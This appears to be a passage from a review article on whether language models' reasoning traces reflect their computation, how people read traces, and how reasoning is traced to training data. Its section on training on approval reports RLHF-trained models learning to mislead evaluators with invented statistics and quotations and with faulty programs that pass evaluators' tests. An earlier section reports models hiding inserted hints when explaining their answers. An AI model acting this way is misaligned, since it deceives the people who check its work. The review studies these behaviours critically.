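A measure that counts only changed answers can't distinguish between those two possibilities, which causes problems when developers use it as a training reward. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models rewarded for sensitivity to inserted errors may learn to explore and correct themselves less. Rewards based on cutting the trace short are similarly flawed, because a model can earn them by leaving out useful information and guessing. Under two such rewards, 27% and 30% of traces explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% under the paper's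 method, which uses scrambled traces.

Results from inserting errors into the trace vary widely. *Lie to Me* notes that Lanham and colleagues found large differences between tasks, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the trace's causal role to task difficulty. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) compared errors in the trace with errors in the question. When reasoning about a molecule, its models often named the functional groups (characteristic clusters of atoms) that the molecule contained. Corrupting such a statement in the trace changed 1% to 11% of answers, while corrupting the same kind of information in the question changed 16% to 78%. Replacing the whole trace changed about 30% of previously correct answers. The models therefore used something in the trace, but mostly not the statements about functional groups that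 a chemist would look for.

Other interventions have much stronger effects. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning traces of three models and found, over 45,000 samples, that this reliably changed their answers. When asked to explain the change, the models left out the inserted reasoning in over 90% of cases with extreme hints. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), models under pressure from a user sometimes reached the right conclusion in the trace but then gave a wrong answer.

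If altering a model's reasoning trace reliably changes its answer, then the trace matters to the answer, but it may not describe the whole computation. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may depend on its trace and still use other processes that it doesn't put into words.

### Strengthening a conversational feature

Researchers can also intervene inside the network without editing the question or the trace. The most discussed example is a study by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) at Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, they propose that reasoning models do well partly because their traces simulate an argument between several points of view.

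The researchers first collected traces for 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four conversational behaviours in them: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, bringing perspectives into conflict and reconciling them. After correcting for trace length, the researchers found that asking and answering questions was 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in those of the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3, and shifting perspective was 21.3 points more common. QwQ-32B differed even more from its non-reasoning counterpart. In one chemistry trace, Gemini identified five perspectives, including a sceptical verifier.

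The researchers checked this method on transcripts of human debates, where Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the real numbers. This shows that Gemini can distinguish the speakers in a debate, but not that a model's trace contains separate voices, since a trace has no known number of speakers to compare the estimates with.

To test causation, Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation in conversation, such as "Oh!". The test used a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, not R1 itself. At each token, the researchers changed the activity h in one layer by adding a multiple of the feature's direction v:

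new h = h + 10v.

The model then attempted 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 reaches a target of 32. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it, with −10 instead of 10, lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features also raised accuracy, by about 4 percentage points more than strengthening random non-conversational features.

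This is good evidence that something connected with the feature affects accuracy, but it doesn't show that conversation is the cause. With the feature strengthened, the model also checked its results about six more times per trace, and any change that makes a model keep trying combinations should help with Countdown. The LessWrong post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that some unknown process could produce both the dialogue and the better reasoning. Suppressing the feature reduced all four conversational behaviours but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, so the model's normal performance on these puzzles seems to depend little on them.

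The training experiments are stronger, according to the post. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and rewarded only right answers and correct formatting, but conversational behaviour still increased. They also gave some models example dialogues before this training and gave others example monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, the dialogue group had reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue group 28%. The two Qwen models later reached similar accuracy, but in a Llama model the gap grew to 40% against 18%. However, the monologue shown in the paper goes straight to a solution, so the dialogues may have helped because they demonstrated false starts and corrections. A monologue with as many false starts would be a better control.

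None of these experiments measures how closely the model's reasoning resembles human reasoning, since Kim and colleagues did not apply their coding scheme to people thinking aloud. They explicitly decline to say whether a trace is a simulated group discussion or a single mind simulating one. Human text contains many arguments, and a model trained on it could learn their form because it is a useful way to organise a search. The trace would then resemble human argument and affect the answer, but the process that produced it might have little else in common with human thought.

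### The case against reading traces as thought

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University rejects interpreting traces as thinking. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that the intermediate text improves answers but deny that its meaning to a human reader explains the improvement. Training with outcome rewards doesn't force the text to be sound, and phrases such as "wait" and "aha" may simply imitate how people write in the training data. The group also cites *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), in which small models trained to solve mazes often found correct paths after producing invalid search logs. Models trained on logs from unrelated mazes did about as well.

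Their alternative is to treat the trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learnt to write for itself. For a task T, a useful addition A satisfies

P(the model solves T when given T and A) > P(the model solves T when given T alone).

This condition does not require A to be readable. Kambhampati and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its traces. They say that further training on readable English traces made its answers less accurate.

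The argument shows that human-sounding text isn't enough to infer human-like thought, but some of its claims go too far. Kambhampati and colleagues write that a model has no internal state for an "aha" to reflect, but Boppana and colleagues' probes found large internal shifts in responses that contain such moments. Kambhampati and colleagues also object that studies such as Kim and colleagues' fail to connect the narrative of a trace with the result, but Kim and colleagues' interventions do address that connection, even if they don't settle it. A maze model with half a billion parameters, trained from scratch on search logs, may also be a poor guide to a large model that learnt from human explanations.

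An invalid or unfaithful trace can also carry computation that the model needs. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which extends the work on swapped traces to school mathematics, cautions that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful internal reasoning. Young's second study cites an argument by the evaluation organisation METR that even unfaithful traces can help people monitor a model.

Suppose a model multiplies 23 by 17 by writing 230 and then 161, but calls the 161 "a correction for rounding". The description is false, since 161 is 23 × 7, yet the model may still need the number to reach 391. Editing the number and the description separately would test whether the model uses each one. If changing 161 to 151 makes the answer 381, the model uses the written number. If replacing the false description with a true one, or with a different false one, never changes the answer, the model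 isn't using the description to reach it, even if the description sounds like a person explaining a sum.

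## Studies of people who read model reasoning

A reasoning trace that misdescribes the model's computation might still help a person check the answer, which is all the checkable target requires. Whether it helps depends on the reader as well as the text, so researchers have to test traces with people.

Studies of people who read model reasoning have measured how clear a trace seems to readers, how well they catch its errors, and how well they can predict the model's behavior from it. Suppose a model adds 147 and 291 column by column, omits the carry and gets 338. One reader may find the trace perfectly clear and accept the answer. Another may notice the missing carry. A third may also predict that the model will make the same mistake on 147 + 255 and answer 392.

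### How clear a trace seems

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the traces that train a model best are also the ones people find clearest. Their questions concerned events that overlap in time, and each came with the facts needed to answer it. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on right answers paired with one of four kinds of trace:

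- DeepSeek-R1's own traces, from questions it had answered correctly
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, which GPT-4o-mini wrote
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after the fact
- correct traces that a program built by extracting the relevant facts

R1's traces gave the highest accuracy on the test questions in three of the four models, all except Qwen3-8B. The program-built traces and a set of deliberately incorrect traces gave the lowest accuracy, and the summaries and explanations usually came in between.

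The researchers then recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of trace. Each person read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5, then rated the work involved:

| | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
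| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Readers also rated R1's traces lowest for predictability, or how well they could anticipate the next step. The paper labels all these figures medians, but a median of whole-number ratings can't be 4.84, so they are probably averages. Bhambri and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the second and third rows, which cover whether the trace has gaps and agrees with the given facts, not whether it reflects the model's computation.

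Readers least liked the traces that trained the best models, and the reverse was true of the program-built traces. This is good evidence that a trace can be useful to a model without being clear to people. It is weaker evidence that clarity harms training, because R1's traces are also wordier than the alternatives and may contain more material to learn from. Since R1 had answered all of those questions correctly, the ratings can't show which kind of trace would have exposed a mistake.

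### Predicting the model

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested it with 28 volunteers. They saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" The volunteers made predictions without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

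The explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the new question, but could mislead them when it contained a plausible detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred what the model would conclude about police officers.

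When language models made the predictions instead, explanations improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weaker one. But the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so results from simulated readers are a poor guide to what people understand. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations written for users were better for predicting a model than raw reasoning traces, which were 5.4 times as long on average. This fits the ratings of R1's traces, but it may not hold for people because the predictors were language models.

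Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how a model uses its own reasoning trace. They removed one earlier sentence at a time from traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school mathematics problems, then had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the removed one. Eighty university graduates then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences a target sentence depended on. As a hint, participants saw how the target sentence would begin if the correct choice were removed from the trace.

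Readers chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. Their accuracy was 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. On the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

One question shows why the test is so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". A reader might reasonably pick the sentence that restates the problem instead, since it includes the 60 metres.

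In the example, removing a filler phrase changed what the model wrote next. This supports a narrower conclusion than Levy and colleagues' claim that models use language very differently from people. The removal may only have delayed the statement about the 60 metres, and the test doesn't check whether the final answer would change. Still, readers will often be wrong if they treat a trace as a record of which step led to which.

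### Catching errors

The most direct way to test whether people can check a model's reasoning is to see whether they can find a mistake in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. The problems covered school mathematics, factual questions and logic puzzles. GPT-5 solved each problem in six formats, and the researchers kept 27 problems that it got right in all six. They planted a single error in some of the reasoning traces. Each participant looked for errors in all six versions of one problem, some correct and some not. A false alarm means reporting an error in a correct trace.

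| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Errors located | Easy to understand (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Majority answer from several traces | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| Filled-in template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

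Participants in this study located 95.5% of the errors with a plain trace, against 60.0% with a direct answer, so the study doesn't show that traces fail to help people judge outputs. The direct answer is a slightly odd baseline because it offers little reasoning in which to locate an error, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. Their clearer finding is that extra structure can be popular without being useful. More participants preferred the plan than any other format, but participants located only 57.1% of the errors in it. They found the subproblems harder to understand than the plan but located 90.5% of the errors in them.

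The false-alarm rates are much less certain. Each format received at most 50 judgements, divided between correct and faulty traces, so 7.7% is probably 2 out of 26 and 20.8% is probably 5 out of 24. A difference of three false alarms could easily be due to chance. The differences in how well readers located errors are too large to attribute to chance, although the type and position of the planted errors may explain part of them.

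Most of these problems were easy enough for a participant to work out. Checking is harder when readers can't solve the problem themselves, and Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied that case. They recruited 125 high school graduates and gave each of them eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged each answer and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

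| What the group saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues describe traces as "persuasive but not informative" and say that they make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their own figures don't support this for the full trace. It raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so readers did become slightly better at telling them apart. The researchers' measure of false trust is

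false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted).

The trace lowered this from 47.3% with no explanation to 41.9%. A fairer criticism is that the trace did not protect readers against wrong answers, since they still accepted more than half of them.

Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments on both sides, which gave the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. The idea is promising, but the evidence is weak because each group judged about 100 wrong answers. If the judgements were independent, the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% would have a standard error of about 7 points, nearly as large as the difference. Summaries, which are how closed models show their reasoning, improved correct judgements by only 2.4 points.

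### Why ratings are a poor test

Palod and colleagues also asked readers whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Readers said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full traces. But the one-sided arguments, which got the best ratings, could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answers, because a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them afterwards.

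Readers didn't judge answers more accurately when they rated the trace helpful, either. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they called a trace unhelpful, those figures were 35.6% and 66.7%. Readers rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion. Even so, a developer who chose explanations by these ratings would have favoured the ones whose answers readers accepted.

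When readers rate how well they understand a trace, they report a feeling that fluent text can produce whether or not the reasoning is sound. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports the same problem with deliberately flawed reasoning: the more readers agreed with and trusted the model, the fewer errors they detected. Readers seldom noticed missing steps, perhaps because people automatically supply unstated premises. Ratings of effort are still useful, since few people will check a trace that exhausts them, but a test of understanding needs questions that readers can get wrong. *ReTrace* (2025), a study of visual displays for traces, for example, asked participants to summarise the model's strategy, find the step where it became confident and judge whether its answer was right.

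### Training on approval

If approval is a poor measure of correctness, training a model to win approval could make its errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models now several generations old. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training with a reward model that predicts human preferences.

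In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one built from human judgements of such arguments and one from general chatbot preferences. In the other task, they rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

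| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the correctness of the outputs. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. They still used the full three minutes after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so neither group was trying less hard. The model's arguments for wrong answers, which had often contradicted themselves before training, became consistent, and the model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics and quotations. Its faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators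 wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first published as a LessWrong post in December 2025. They examined the code and found that the training program had cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. In roughly 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't check its answers, so training could reward almost nothing except persuasive argument.

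Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, the full passages and a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the choice of model or the added reasoning also mattered. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the information, because human evaluators also work with limited information. However, the original paper doesn't mention the cuts and presents the training as standard.

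The challenge undermines the claim that ordinary training produces a model whose wrong answers people often approve, but it doesn't change the finding that people approved about two thirds of the wrong answers after training. The original experiment is better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its reward can reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The challenge affects the programming result less, because the cuts there removed part of the problem in only about a third of cases, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that training. They also didn't repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would find the corrected model's wrong answers, about 28% of all its answers, easier or harder to catch.

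## Tracing a model's reasoning to its training documents

A reader can judge whether a reasoning trace is convincing but can't tell from it where the model learnt to reason that way. Finding out requires measuring how much the output depends on particular documents. The direct test is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the two versions. This is impractical for billions of documents, so researchers instead estimate the effect of removing a document, search the training text for passages that the model repeats, or check whether the model does worse on problems that are rare in the data.

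### How an influence function works

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training document counted for slightly more or less. Training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over N documents. The loss L(z, θ) is high when the model gives the text of document z a low probability. Now suppose that one document, z, gets a small extra weight ε:

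new objective = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At the old best parameters, θ*, the average loss was at its lowest point, so it had no slope in any direction. The extra term adds a slope of ε∇L(z, θ*), where ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one per parameter. The parameters then move until the slope of the original loss cancels the new one. How far they move depends on how sharply the loss curves: a short step is enough in a narrow valley, but a flat valley floor requires a long one. The Hessian, H, is the table of these curvatures, with an entry for every pair of parameters. Dividing by the curvature gives

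change in parameters ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The last step is to multiply this by the sensitivity of the output to each parameter. If f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, then

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

A positive value means that more weight on z would raise f. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N.

A toy example shows how accurate the estimate is. The "documents" are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the only parameter is θ, with a loss of (z − θ)²/2 for each number z. The best θ is the mean, 3. At that point, the slope of the loss for 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the curvature of the average loss is 1, so the method estimates that adding weight ε to the 6 moves the best θ by 3ε. Removing the 6 means setting ε to −1/3, so the method predicts that θ will fall by 1, to 2, while the true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

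The prediction is wrong because the formula uses the curvature with the 6 still included. Without the 6, the curvature drops to 2/3, and the same slope moves the mean by 1.5 instead of 1. This error is negligible for one document among millions, but it matters again when researchers remove many documents together. Adding up the separate predictions for removing 2 and 6 gives a mean of about 2.33, but the actual mean is 1, the only number left.

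*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews further problems that arise with language models. The formula assumes that training reached a true minimum, which it rarely does. The real effect of removing a document also varies with the randomness of training. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers of the network as independent. Studies that use it usually cover only the feed-forward parts of each layer and leave out the attention heads.

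### Procedures in the pretraining data

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of reasoning with this method. The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of the line through two points. For the other half, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose tasks that each model got right at least 80% of the time. The output f was the log-probability of the model's whole answer, including its reasoning steps.

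If a document raised the probability of one slope answer, it tended to raise the others too. For the smaller model, the average correlation of influence scores over all 5 million documents was 0.32 between pairs of slope questions and 0.06 between pairs of factual questions. For the larger model, the correlation was 0.89 between a question about the points (94, 62) and (95, 19) and one about (90, 20) and (94, 64). These two questions share a procedure but no calculation, so Ruis and colleagues infer that the influential documents supply procedural knowledge.

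However, the two answers also share their wording and layout. The researchers therefore added control questions that look similar but need no reasoning, such as one that states the slope of a line and then asks for it. For each task, they found the highest correlation between any of its questions and a question that needed no reasoning. They then counted how many of the 190 pairs of questions within the task exceeded it:

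| Task | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 120 | 138 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 84 | not tested |
| Linear equations | not tested | 34 |

Ruis and colleagues concede in their appendix that superficial similarities mainly explain the correlations for linear equations. The evidence for shared procedures is therefore good for calculating slopes but weaker for arithmetic.

They also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer to each question. For factual questions, they found it 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one. For reasoning questions, they found it twice with the smaller model, each time spread over separate documents, and never with the larger one. (The paper gives the smaller model's share as 7.4%, though two out of 40 would be 5%.)

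This contrast is less striking than it looks, because people write down the height of Mount Everest far more often than they write down (7 − 4) × 7. In a wider search of the sample, the researchers found answers to single steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. A fairer comparison considers only documents known to contain a relevant answer and asks how many of them ranked in the top 0.02%, or roughly the top 1,000:

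| Documents in the top 0.02% | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Containing a factual answer | 35 of 73 | 15 of 17 |
| Containing the answer to a reasoning step | 9 of 43 | 4 of 7 |

The researchers searched the top documents more thoroughly than the rest, so all four shares are probably too high. The difference is in the same direction as before but much smaller. The larger model's figures are based on very few documents.

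A document can also contain an answer but be influential for another reason. The second most influential document for (5 − 3) × 12 was a worksheet on the order of operations that happens to include 5 − 3. It was among the top ten documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so its influence probably comes mostly from the method it demonstrates. For the slope questions, documents that give the formula in code or mathematics were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1).

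Code was over-represented among the influential documents for reasoning. Material from the question-and-answer sites of StackExchange appeared at least ten times as often near the top of the rankings as in the training data, and other code about twice as often. But code was also over-represented among the documents that most lowered the probability of the answers, and for the control questions that need no reasoning. Code evidently affects such answers strongly, but the rankings don't establish that it teaches reasoning.

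The study is also limited by its elementary tasks and its small sample of the corpus. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead be retrieving answers from rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely because the documents they found are plainly relevant and arithmetic with small numbers should not require rare documents.

The scores also measure influence on the probability of an answer, not on its correctness. A document could make the phrase "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses" more likely without improving the arithmetic. As a partial check, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, some of which require calculation. Removing the 2,000 most influential examples before training reduced accuracy to 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 at random. This supports the method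 for fine-tuning, but the same check for pretraining would have required too much compute.

Finally, the rankings cover only pretraining documents. The versions of the models that produced the answers had also learnt from examples of good responses, and the study did not score those examples.

### Influence during later training

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to this later stage. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 problems with reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. For f, they used the average log-probability of 100 correct answers. Difficult mathematics problems had the most influence on mathematics and also helped with programming, while easy programming problems helped most with programming.

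They then tested the scores by replacing easy mathematics problems in the data with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for high school students, rose from 10% to 20%, and accuracy on a programming benchmark rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The AIME gain amounts to about three problems, because the competition has only 30.

Kou and colleagues also estimated the influence of single sentences. They deleted a sentence from a training trace and recalculated the influence of the whole trace:

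influence of a sentence = influence of the trace − influence of the trace without it.

Sentences in which a model looks for another approach after reaching the right answer had a positive influence on both mathematics and programming. Earlier experiments found that such rechecking often has no effect on the answer the model is about to give. These results are compatible because a passage that doesn't change one model's answer may still help another model trained on it.

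The study also shows that a model's reasoning can depend on human reasoning indirectly. The influential traces came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, whose training data are not public. Tracing the Qwen model's habits back to people would require a second attribution study on that model.

### Whether the rankings can be trusted

Ruis and colleagues judged the influential documents by whether they looked relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test in which they knew beforehand which documents a model had learnt from. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one small model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences containing it. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. To isolate the pattern, they ranked each sentence by its influence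 on the correct version of an item minus its influence on an incorrect one.

For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the target pattern, compared with at most 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". Many of the others were still relevant. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could support the reflexive because it also links a pronoun to the boy.

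For facts from Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one. This weakens the argument from missing answers. If sentences that state a fact are often missing from the top of the ranking even when the model learned the fact, the absence of 7 − 4 = 3 doesn't prove that the model worked out the answer. However, the experiment didn't test reasoning, and its models were much smaller than those Ruis and colleagues used.

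Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, ran the closest test on reasoning. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on half web text and half arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that required multiplying and then adding. They tested the models on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never occurred in the arithmetic data. The larger model solved all 200, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

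Their attribution method, MAGIC, works backwards through the actual training steps to calculate how each block of 512 tokens affected the final loss. It doesn't need the Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum. To check the scores, Lee and colleagues removed sets of blocks, retrained the model and correlated the predicted ranking of the effects with the real one. Over 100 training steps, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 for the larger model. Over a full run of the smaller model, about 30,000 steps, the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. After they corrected for this, the correlation was only about 0.2.

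Even accurate scores did not carry over to another training run. When Lee and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the new ranking of the same blocks had almost no correlation with the old one (between −0.01 and 0.09). In these models, which document taught the model something therefore depends on the run. The patterns for whole kinds of document did recur across runs, so researchers can still identify which kinds matter.

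The researchers also deleted one kind of arithmetic text at a time and continued training from a point where the model could solve 17 of the 200 problems:

| Text deleted | Problems solved afterwards |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single sums, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Code that performs the calculation | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |

Deleting training documents gives better evidence that a model depends on them than any influence score does, because it measures the effect directly. But the worked examples had the same format as the test, so without them the model may have lost the format rather than the ability to combine operations. The model may also have managed without the code because the other texts described the same kinds of calculation.

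Another comparison in the study makes code look more important. Before a short phase of arithmetic training, one small model learnt only from code and another only from web text. After that phase, the model trained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, while the other solved 26. Code can therefore prepare a model to learn arithmetic, and scores for the arithmetic phase alone would not measure this benefit.

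### Searching for matching text

Searching the training data for the model's words takes much less computation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a search tool for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data. For each response, the tool finds the longest passages that also occur word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens of training text, including data from later stages of training. It keeps those with the rarest combinations of words and shows the documents that contain them. The search takes about 4.5 seconds, whereas computing influence scores for one question over a whole corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining.

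One of their examples is a problem from the 2024 AIME, which an OLMo model solved correctly. Part of its working was the calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10:

10! / (4! (10 − 4)!) = 210.

The same line, in the same notation, appears in the post-training data, but this does not show that the model copied it. Anyone who knows the formula would write this line, so a model could produce it after learning the formula from other examples. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the model's output.

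Text matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than another method did, because each new name breaks a match into shorter pieces that many documents share. Text matching has the same problem with reasoning. The JavaScript function for slopes shares no long passage with an answer about the points (94, 62) and (95, 19), so word-for-word search would overlook the documents that Ruis and colleagues consider most important.

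Looser matching gives mixed results. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, it found the target sentences for reflexives perfectly and did about as well as the best influence method on one other grammatical pattern, but did worse on the remaining two and on facts. Text matching looks for documents that resemble an answer, while influence functions look for documents that changed its probability, so neither can replace the other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of attribution may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

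### Success on rare problems

Researchers can also test a model's dependence on its training data without tracing individual documents. If a model multiplies by a general procedure, it should do about as well with rare numbers as with common ones. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy with how often numbers occurred in the pretraining data. Accuracy correlated strongly with frequency, and the gap between frequent and infrequent numbers was especially large in multiplication. Accuracy also rose with frequency when models converted years into months, even though this always means multiplying by 12.

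This finding resembles GPT-4's counting 30 letters more accurately than 29. It is hard to explain if a model applies one reliable procedure to every number, but it doesn't show that the models retrieved stored answers. A model might use the same procedure throughout and represent rare numbers less accurately. Common numbers are also often small or round, which makes the sums easier for anyone. The models in the study are old, and current ones make so few mistakes in simple arithmetic that a similar test would need harder problems.

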